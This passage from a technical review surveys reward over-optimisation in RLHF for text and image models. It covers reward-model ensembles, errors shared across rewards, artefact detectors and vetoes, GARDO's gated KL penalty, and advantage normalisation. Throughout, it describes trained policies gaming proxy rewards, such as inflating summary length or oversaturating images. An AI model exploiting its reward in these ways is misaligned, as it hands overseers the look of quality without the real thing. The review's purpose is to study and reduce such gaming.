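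Taking the minimum or the median also requires scores on a common scale, which preference models don't necessarily produce. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, so two equally accurate models can give very different scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps the scores centred near zero.

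### Two early tests on text

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They trained the five proxy reward models in each ensemble on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

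With best-of-n sampling, no over-optimisation appeared under either cautious rule, even when choosing from 12,500 answers per prompt. Using the mean did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a β of 0.01 prevented it over 3,000 training steps, with no notable loss in gold score. With a single reward model, preventing it took a β of 0.2, which lowered the gold score. An ensemble apparently removes enough of the exploits that a much weaker penalty can prevent the rest.

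Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean score, but only about 20% when the objective also penalised disagreement. This fits the idea that a policy trained on the mean drifts towards outputs that some members score too highly. Adding a fifth member to an ensemble of four usually helped little.

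Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from human annotators. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But on two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time when each chose the best of 16 answers.

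Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and the ensemble members' scores averaged, best-of-n summaries beat the starting model's summaries 90.0% of the time when the members differed in pretraining and 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, against 85.3% for a single reward model. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from the same pretrained model, so they differed only in fine-tuning.

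With reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was most common when training used a single reward model and least common when it used an ensemble of reward models that had been pretrained differently. These results come from scoring with a larger reward model used only for evaluation, which had learned from the same preference data as the reward models used in training. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate judge that had not learned from that data, revealed more over-optimisation.

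### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that policies developed even when the ensemble's members had different pretraining:

- Assistant answers took the form of lists about half the time, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied longer passages from the post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
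- The same summaries left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

In each case, all the reward models in the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with the habit. Human annotators had shown at most a slight preference for longer summaries, but training amplified it far beyond anything in the data.

A simple model shows why a larger ensemble does not help with errors that all its members share. Suppose each member's error on an output is b + e, where b is the same for every member and e is independent noise with standard deviation s. The average of k members then has error b plus noise with standard deviation s/√k. Five members reduce the noise by 55% and a hundred reduce it by 90%, but b stays the same. Penalising variance between members doesn't help either, because adding b to every score leaves the variance unchanged. Similarly, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026)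 proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is optimal for the members' average reward, including any bias in that average.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), another text-only study, used less compute by replacing three separate reward models with one model that had three output layers, and reached similar gold scores. But the three outputs share nearly all of the network, so they are likely to share more errors than models with separate pretraining would.

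### Image rewards with a common blind spot

Developers of image generators usually combine rewards that measure different things, instead of several copies of one reward. This looks like a way around shared errors, since an object detector and a model of human taste have little reason to make the same mistakes. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* tested the idea on Janus-Pro, a model that both reads and generates images, in versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

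- HPS, the learned model of human preference
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the things named in the prompt
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Training the smaller model on a single reward raised that reward and related scores but lowered others. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the detector and ORM scores, and the run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or ORM raised that reward but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier and more moderate gains, though the images still had the oversaturated colours that HPS rewards.

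All four rewards also led to structural artefacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether existing rewards penalise such faults, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair had the same prompt, and only one contained artefacts. In the last column of the table, a tie counts as half.

| Reward | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Faulty image scored higher | Accuracy |
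|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| ArtifactReward (new) | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The low accuracies have different causes. Grounding DINO and ORM are mostly insensitive to artefacts. They gave most pairs identical scores, but when the scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three times out of four. HPS and DeQA did no better than chance, and the aesthetic score and MANIQA rated the faulty image higher more often than not.

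These results help explain why adding the detector to HPS did not remove the artefacts. On the 143 pairs where the detector's scores tied, the HPS score alone would determine which image received the higher reward. In one pair, of rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, both images scored 0.4 with the detector and 1.0 with ORM, but the faulty image scored 0.336 with HPS and the clean one 0.329. The faulty image therefore scores higher under any weighted sum of the three rewards with positive weights, and also under their minimum.

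### Adding a reward for artefacts

ArtifactReward, the study's remedy, uses a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability that the model answers "no", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The researchers improved the question without training the model. An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the question in response to the model's mistakes on about 200 labelled images and kept the wordings that worked best. The paper does not describe a separate test set, so the 80% accuracy figure may be somewhat too high.

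Training with ArtifactReward is a more demanding test. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge of the world. Each cell shows the rating without ArtifactReward, then the rating with it.

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
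| HPS | 0.416 → 0.426 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 → 0.447 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.442 → 0.467 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.478 → 0.478 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |

Training on HPS alone made the images less realistic and less faithful to the prompt, which is over-optimisation. Adding the detector raised both realism and faithfulness above their levels before training. Including ArtifactReward as well raised realism in every case but usually lowered the aesthetic rating, which the researchers attribute to less saturated colours.

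With the smaller model, by contrast, every reward raised the realism rating above the untrained model's even without ArtifactReward, although the images contained visible artefacts. Adding ArtifactReward raised the rating further. On a second benchmark, LMM4LMM, ArtifactReward improved scores in most settings, but the larger model trained on HPS and the detector scored the same with or without it. All of these ratings come from automatic judges, and a vision-language judge may miss some of the same faults that ArtifactReward misses.

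### Why other studies report more success

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that adding a second reward made over-optimisation less severe. They trained two Stable Diffusion models with PPO, using a network that predicts each reward separately from the partly denoised image. When trained on GenEval alone, the model drew the right objects but simplified or omitted the background. Adding HPS as the second reward made the scenes richer again. They report that this delayed over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, and they still recommend stopping training early.

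Their evidence for this is a set of example images, since their multi-reward results include only the scores used in training. Joint training also slowed progress on each reward. After 300 iterations, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had a GenEval score of 0.98 when trained on GenEval alone and 0.92 when trained on GenEval, HPS and CLIP together. Some of the improvement could therefore come from slower training, which gives the model less opportunity to exploit each reward.

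Liang and colleagues also say that the KL penalty mainly slows training, and that runs with and without it look similarly hacked at similar rewards. This conflicts with the Flow-GRPO experiments, where two runs reached the same GenEval score but only the one with the penalty kept its image quality. The Flow-GRPO result is stronger evidence because it uses a held-out measure, although the difference in training algorithms may also matter.

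Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, found that simply adding rewards together can make matters worse. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo by following the gradients of four reward models. HPS and HP measure human preference, while CLIP and ICT measure how well an image fits its prompt. On two sets of human choices, CLIP predicted the preferred image 60% of the time, HPS 73%, ICT 88% and HP 88%. Ba and colleagues call the first two weak and the last two strong. (ICT and one of the test sets come from their own earlier work, which may favour it.)

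Their explanation for over-optimisation is that the highest score an honest image can earn varies from prompt to prompt. A single high target for all prompts therefore pushes some images beyond what honest improvement can achieve. Their method sets separate targets in several steps:

1. The original model generates 50 images for each prompt.
2. The method keeps the images on the Pareto front, meaning those for which no other image is at least as good on every reward and better on one.
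3. Training moves the scores of new images towards the scores on this front, using optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of points at the lowest total distance.
4. GPT-4o regularly inspects the images for early signs of exploitation. When it finds them, training drops the weak reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint.
5. Once only strong rewards remain, training updates the targets using its own best new images.

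The researchers then counted how often each method's image beat the original model's image on both strong rewards. This happened for 48% of prompts with their method, 36% with training on HP alone, and 26% to 30% with weighted sums of all four rewards. Adding the other three rewards to HP in a weighted sum therefore gave a worse result than using HP alone, even though the measure includes one of the added rewards.

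The method also raised three scores not used in its training (the aesthetic score, PickScore and ImageReward), while all four weighted sums slightly lowered PickScore. Ten people compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the new method's images to the original model's 76% of the time, to those from a weighted sum 80% of the time and to those from HP alone 61% of the time.

These findings conflict less with the Janus-Pro study than they seem to. Liang and colleagues and Ba and colleagues tested whether a combination of rewards gave better images than a single reward. On WISE, the larger Janus-Pro model also did better with HPS and the detector together than with either alone. The Janus-Pro researchers also tested whether a specific fault had disappeared, and it had not. The combined rewards also had different weaknesses. GenEval does not check the background, but HPS scores attractive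 scenes higher, so it can correct that omission. Neither Grounding DINO nor HPS reliably gives a lower score to an image with a duplicated limb. Nobody appears to have tested ICT and HP on the 202 pairs, so it is unclear whether Ba and colleagues' strong rewards would do better on artefacts.

### Using detectors as vetoes

A model can learn to exploit a reward for avoiding a known fault. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, tried to limit this risk by letting detectors cancel a reward but not increase it. Their main reward is a preference model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from different models. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on this reward alone, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then declined. The same happened with PickScore.

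They therefore added a checklist reward, the share of yes-or-no questions about the prompt that a vision-language model answers with "yes". A second checklist penalises unrequested content, but only for prompts that call for a literal reading. It does not apply to a prompt for a country road in an Impressionist style, for example, because the image could reasonably include flowers. They rescale each reward by its own mean and standard deviation before summing, which stops the reward with the widest range from dominating.

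The detectors look for exploits that the researchers had already seen, including garbled text and photographic realism in images meant to be cartoons. If z is the rescaled preference score, the vetoed score is

z − v · max(z, 0)

where v is 1 if a relevant detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. An image with garbled text and a z of 1.5 drops to 0, while one with a z of −0.5 stays where it is. An image without exploits gains nothing extra, so the policy cannot raise its reward just by pleasing the detectors. It can still profit from any exploit they miss.

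In blind votes on Arena, the trained FLUX.2-dev scored 1202 and the original scored 1133. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Human voters are a much better check than another reward model, but the gain comes from the whole recipe, which also averages the weights of separately trained policies.

### Making a single reward model harder to fool

Some methods improve one reward model instead of adding others. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, replace an image's score with the lowest score found among slightly altered versions of it:

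robust score = minimum of r(x + δ), over all changes δ no larger than ρ

This resembles the minimum rule for ensembles, with small changes to the image in place of different models. In practice, the method takes one small step in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. It applies the same idea to the generator's parameters.

The reasoning is that an exploit often depends on fine details, so a tiny change can remove its high score. When Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, the more sensitive the reward was to such changes, the lower the images scored on PickScore (correlation −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). The method should be less effective against a broad bias, such as one towards saturated colours, because slightly altered versions of a saturated image are still saturated.

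An older approach gives the reward model more information. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, trained LLaVA, a vision-language model, to describe images without inventing details. They collected 10,000 human comparisons in which annotators put accuracy first, and trained a reward model on them. The reward model started from the same kind of vision-language model as the policy, and in early experiments it sometimes failed to detect details the policy had invented. Several reward models built this way would probably have shared the weakness.

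The researchers therefore gave the reward model facts that the policy did not receive: five human-written captions for most images, and written explanations of the correct answer for some questions. The reward model had these facts both when learning from the comparisons and when scoring new responses. If a response mentioned a dog and none of the captions did, the reward model had evidence against the response that did not depend on its own reading of the image.

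Sun and colleagues also penalised wrong answers to questions with a known answer, penalised length because longer responses tended to hallucinate more, and kept a KL penalty. On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers relative to those of a text-only GPT-4, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 86.3% to 94.1% and the 13-billion-parameter model from 85.2% to 95.6%. These gains come from the full set of changes, so they do not show how much the captions contributed. Captions also leave out most small details, so a response that invents one may still go unpenalised.

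## Applying the penalty only where reward models disagree

An ensemble of reward models can also determine which outputs receive a KL penalty. *GARDO*, a December 2025 paper on image generators, trains the policy on a single proxy reward and uses two other reward models only to identify images whose high scores look unjustified. The aim is to match the learning speed of training without a penalty, while still penalising the images most likely to exploit the reward.

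### The gate

The two auxiliary models are the aesthetic score and ImageReward. GARDO first calculates each image's win rate under each model, meaning the share of the batch that the image outscores. This puts models with different scales on a common footing. It then calculates

uncertainty = win rate under the proxy − average win rate under the auxiliary models

A KL penalty with a β of 0.04 applies only to the roughly 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. Suppose a batch has five images, the proxy is text accuracy, and the gate picks one image. Each win is worth 0.2.

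| Image | Text accuracy | Win rate, text | Win rate, aesthetic | Win rate, ImageReward | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

Image A has perfect text but ranks last on both auxiliary models, which could happen if a sign is legible but its background is ruined. Only A receives the penalty. Image B has nearly perfect text and ranks first on both, so training can favour it without a penalty. A keeps its high reward, so the gated penalty slows the shift towards images like A but does not reverse it.

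The penalised share starts at 10%. It grows when a batch's average uncertainty is above every value from the last 20 epochs, and shrinks when the average is below all of them. As the formula is written, this average doesn't measure disagreement. Every untied pair of images produces exactly one win, so without ties the average win rate is the same under every model and the average uncertainty is zero, as in the table. Ties under the proxy make the average negative. Images with full marks tie with each other, so the rule tends to penalise a smaller share of images as more of them earn full marks. The effect seems to have been small, since the share stayed around 10%.

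### Resetting the reference model

GARDO replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever the KL divergence between them exceeds 0.0001, and at least every 100 steps. The researchers argue that otherwise the reference model would fall further behind as the policy improved, until the penalty dominated the updates.

Each reset returns the measured divergence to zero, so the penalty no longer sets a fixed limit on total drift. If the policy's predicted velocities shift by the same amount in the same direction during each stage, the total shift after k stages is k times the shift from one stage. The divergence is proportional to the square of the shift, so it is k² times as large. A run of 2,000 steps has at least 20 stages. If each stage ended at a divergence of 0.0001, the policy could finish at a divergence of 0.04 from the original model, 400 times the threshold.

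Resets can also make an exploit harder to unlearn. If the policy has learned an exploit before a reset, the new reference model has it too, and the penalty then discourages the policy from moving away from it. REVA-PO reduced this risk by resetting to the checkpoint with the best validation score. GARDO resets to the current policy regardless of its quality, as Ackermann and colleagues did with text models.

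### Rewarding good images that differ

The last component addresses diversity collapse. GARDO uses DINOv3, a vision model, to convert each image into a list of features, then measures the cosine distance d from each image to its most similar neighbour in the group. It multiplies the image's advantage by d if the advantage is positive and leaves it unchanged otherwise. A good image that nearly duplicates another therefore gets an advantage close to zero, and a bad image can't improve its advantage by being unusual.

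The published formula shrinks nearly all positive advantages, although the paper describes this as amplifying the advantages of diverse images. Before training, the average distance between images for the same prompt is about 0.22, and the nearest neighbour is usually closer than that. Positive advantages would then shrink to less than a quarter of their size on average, while negative ones would be unchanged. This shifts training from seeking high scores towards avoiding low ones, which might limit over-optimisation by itself.

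### Results on object prompts and text

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and on text rendering. They list the aesthetic score and ImageReward among their "unseen" measures, but they also use both to help decide which images receive the penalty. Neither is truly held out, so the table omits them. CLIPScore again measures how well an image fits the prompt, and HPSv3 is a newer version of HPS. "No division" means the run did not divide advantages by the standard deviation.

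| Task and method | Steps | Proxy reward | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.58 (text) | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| **GenEval** | | | | | | |
| No penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| No penalty, no division | 2,000 | 0.94 | 22.06 | 28.5 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| β = 0.01, no division | 2,000 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
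| GARDO without diversity weighting | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.10 | 28.6 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
| **Text rendering** | | | | | | |
| No penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 27.9 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| No penalty, no division | 600 | 0.92 | 22.05 | 28.0 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| β = 0.01, no division | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 28.6 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without diversity weighting | 600 | 0.91 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
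| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 22.31 | 28.7 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

GARDO improved as much on GenEval as the unpenalised run and avoided about 86% of that run's HPSv3 loss, though HPSv3 and PickScore both ended slightly below their starting values. The fixed penalty kept all three measures above their starting values but reached a GenEval score of only 0.81.

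Diversity weighting accounts for a good part of the result. Without it, GARDO avoided 63% of the HPSv3 loss and 38% of the PickScore loss. The weighting's effect on the diversity scores is harder to judge, because the researchers measured diversity with the same DINOv3 features that the weighting uses. Passaro and colleagues leave such measures out of their comparisons for this reason.

On text rendering, GARDO matched or exceeded the starting model on all three measures after 600 steps. Another 800 steps raised text accuracy from 0.92 to 0.96, but PickScore and HPSv3 fell below their starting values. The GenEval score, which was not a reward in this run, fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Diversity and both auxiliary scores also declined, and only CLIPScore held steady. This is mild over-optimisation. It is consistent with the concern that resets let the policy keep drifting, although the run does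 not isolate the cause.

### How much the gate contributes

These results can't show whether it matters which images the gate selects. A β of 0.04 on a tenth of the images averages 0.004 per image, less than half the fixed penalty of 0.01. GARDO may have learned faster only because its average penalty was weaker. A fixed β of 0.004, or a β of 0.04 on a random tenth of the images, would test this, but the paper reports neither. It also reports no run with the gate alone or the resets alone.

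The comparison at equal steps also favours the faster method. With longer training, Liu and colleagues' penalised run reached 0.95 on GenEval with its image quality intact. Passaro and colleagues avoid this bias by comparing models when they first reach the same reward. With the RAM algorithm, strengthening the uniform penalty by raising β from 1 to 3 increased diversity at a GenEval score of 0.95, but at a β of 4 the model did not reach that score within the training budget.

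The best evidence for GARDO comes from a test with DiffusionNFT, the faster algorithm mentioned earlier, because the fixed-penalty run continued for longer.

| DiffusionNFT run | Steps | GenEval | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 21.85 | 28.8 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| β = 0.04 | 400 | 0.72 | 22.54 | 29.1 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| β = 0.04 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 21.96 | 29.0 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
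| GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 22.59 | 29.2 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

GARDO had a higher reward than the longer penalised run and did better on every held-out measure, so its advantage here was more than speed. Diversity still fell by a third from its starting value of 21.84.

The researchers also tested whether GARDO helps a model learn to do something the reference model can't. They trained on prompts for one to nine objects and tested on prompts for ten and eleven.

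| Method | Accuracy, trained counts | Accuracy, 10 objects | Accuracy, 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The strong fixed penalty slowed learning on both the object counts used in training and the new ones. A penalty of 0.01 slowed learning on the trained counts but made almost no difference on the new ones. GARDO's lead at ten objects can't come only from weakening the penalty, because it also beat the run with no penalty. Diversity weighting is a plausible explanation, since in a toy problem with several high-reward clusters, it was enough on its own to find a cluster that the reference model rarely produced.

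### Flaws that pass the gate

An exploit that raises an image's rank under all three models produces little or no uncertainty. If image A had also ranked first on both auxiliary models, its uncertainty would have been zero and it would have received no penalty. A uniform penalty would still have limited the exploit.

Different reward models may miss the same structural artefacts, such as duplicated limbs. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* identifies these artefacts as a common failure across diverse reward models. If the aesthetic score and ImageReward often overlook them, a duplicated limb will barely lower an image's average rank. PickScore and HPSv3, which are used for evaluation, are also models of human preference, so they could easily miss the same flaws that pass the gate.

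Training on the auxiliary models directly would not remove a shared flaw either. The researchers tried this without a penalty, giving text accuracy a weight of 0.8 and the two auxiliary models 0.1 each. Text accuracy improved much more slowly than with GARDO. The published comparison covers only text accuracy, so it doesn't show which approach gave better images.

### Dividing by a tiny standard deviation

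*GARDO* also examines a possible cause of over-optimisation within GRPO itself. Suppose four images score 0.801, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.799. Their standard deviation is about 0.0007, so dividing by it gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Four images that score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 get the same advantages, although the differences between their scores are 500 times larger.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a text-only study, explains the problem by treating each score as true quality plus noise. The variance of the scores is then roughly the variance of quality, V, plus the variance of the noise, τ². After the division, noise makes up this share of the variance in the advantages:

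τ² / (V + τ²)

If the standard deviation is 0.001 for noise and 0.1 for quality, noise accounts for 0.01% of the variance in reward. If the images are nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation of only 0.0005, noise accounts for 80%. The advantages are equally large in both cases, so a prompt from which the model can learn almost nothing affects it as much as an informative one.

Random noise should partly cancel out over many prompts, but a consistent bias does not. If a reward model scores darker images 0.001 higher, the division can turn that small difference into a full-strength training signal whenever the images are otherwise equal. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking in image generators.

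The simplest remedy is to subtract the group mean and skip the division. In the GARDO experiments this helped only a little, avoiding 6% of the HPSv3 loss on GenEval and 13% on text rendering. One possible reason is that both rewards are rule-based, and rules often give similar images identical scores instead of slightly different ones. Another is that the baseline may have had only part of the problem, since the Flow-GRPO code, according to *CANDOR* (2026), divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If that standard deviation were 0.2, the four nearly identical images would have advantages of only ±0.005.

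The effect may be larger with learned rewards. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. With DanceGRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, the held-out GenEval score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. With their own method, it reached 0.67. Their method divides by the batch's standard deviation and raises the size of each advantage to a power above 1, which shrinks small differences further. Because it makes both changes at once, the comparison doesn't show how much the division alone contributed.

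Text-only results also suggest that whether removing the division helps depends on the reward. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, removing it improved both quality and diversity with a learned reward, but made little difference on mathematics problems scored as right or wrong. *Part I* (2025) found that removing it stabilised training when scores were tightly clustered. But *GDPO* (2026) trained models to use software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format, and found that 76% of answers were correctly formatted with the division and 0% without it.

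### Comparing images in pairs

Pref-GRPO keeps the division but changes the reward. UnifiedReward-Think, a vision-language model, compares every pair of images in a group of eight, and each image's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. If the comparisons produce a consistent ranking, these win rates run evenly from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.33.

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with this reward and with ordinary scores. UniGenBench, their own benchmark, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether images follow detailed prompts.

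| Training reward | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.30 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 69.46 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

The quality scores rose in every run, even though training on the ordinary scores led to visible exploits. Models trained on HPSv2 produced heavily oversaturated images from about step 160, and those trained on UnifiedReward drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. Either the quality scores come from model versions saved before the worst damage, or the quality measures did not detect it.

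The run with converted scores separates the effect of using win rates from the effect of using a better judge. It greatly reduced the dark style but achieved only 0.7 of the 5.8-point gain on UniGenBench, so most of that gain probably came from the pairwise judge.

Win rates still amplify tiny differences between scores. The scores 0.801, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.799 convert to win rates of 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, which give advantages of 1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15. Using the raw scores without dividing by their standard deviation would shrink these advantages almost to nothing. Win rates do limit the benefit of an extreme score. In a group of eight, a single inflated raw score can earn an advantage of up to 2.65, whereas with win rates the winner of a consistent ranking gets 1.53. This limit may explain the weaker drift better than the illusory advantage does.

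*GARDO* rejects pairwise comparison as too computationally demanding and too narrow, since it needs a preference model. The extra computation looks manageable for small groups. With eight images per group, pairwise comparison increased the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step, and with sixteen, from 5 to 22 seconds. Removing the division adds no computation and works with any reward, including the rules for counting and text. Neither paper compares the two remedies directly.

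Wang and colleagues also reversed a random 10% of the comparisons during training, and the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. This shows that training tolerates random errors, but a judge consistently biased toward dark images would still rank the darkest one first.

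## Reward errors the penalty does not correct

A judge with a consistent bias, such as a preference for dark images, scores the wrong outputs higher in every group, and a KL penalty cannot correct this. The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not whether its outputs have improved. Several proofs make this limit precise, but the experiments published with them used text models, toy problems or, in one case, molecules. Only two of the cases discussed here, on robots and on image generators, are multimodal.

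### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true value of an output plus an error. The risk of over-optimisation depends on how rare very large errors are. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of exceeding a threshold falls at least exponentially as the threshold rises. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are much more common.

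They prove that if the rewards of the reference model's outputs are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen limit. The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Pick a high threshold t, and let q be the reference model's probability of producing an output with a reward above t.
2. Raise that probability to c/t, where c is the desired gain, and keep all other proportions the same.
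3. Each of these outputs earns more than t, so together they add about c or more to the average reward.
4. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log((c/t)/q).
5. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

The new policy behaves like the reference model except on a fraction c/t of its outputs. If true value is light-tailed, the average true value hardly changes, so almost all of the gain in reward is error.

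The table gives the KL divergence in nats for c = 1 under three assumptions about q.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Heavy tail, q = 1/t² | Exponential tail, q = e⁻ᵗ | Normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0059 | 0.99 | 500 |

The average reward rises by about 1 or more in every case. At a β of 0.04, the penalty for the policy in the last row would be only 0.0002 under the heavy-tailed distribution, compared with 20 under the normal one.

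Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the gain in average reward approaches zero as the divergence does. If true value and error are both light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They acknowledge that real reward errors probably aren't independent of true value.

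The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. The problem can't occur with bounded rewards, such as scores for IoU, object counts and text accuracy, which all lie between 0 and 1. It could still occur with learned reward models whose scores are unbounded, although GRPO weakens the effect of an extreme score by converting it to an advantage, which can't exceed 2.65 in a group of eight.

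To see whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed rewards, the researchers tested two text reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on random tokens. They also tested the larger one on 16,000 sequences from a chat model. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, but the larger model's distribution on random tokens was ambiguous.

They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in reward. (The subtraction printed in the paper gives 0.019, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Choosing the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers would produce the same divergence and a far larger gain in reward. Catastrophic exploitation therefore looks unlikely for these two models, but the test included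 no image reward models.

### Exploits that earn full marks

A pass/fail reward can't have a heavy tail, but it can still accept exploits. A known property of the exponential optimum is that outputs with equal rewards keep their reference odds. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) apply this to exploits in *Wrong the Same Way*. For any given prompt, exploits make up the same share of accepted outputs at the optimum as they did before training, whatever the value of β.

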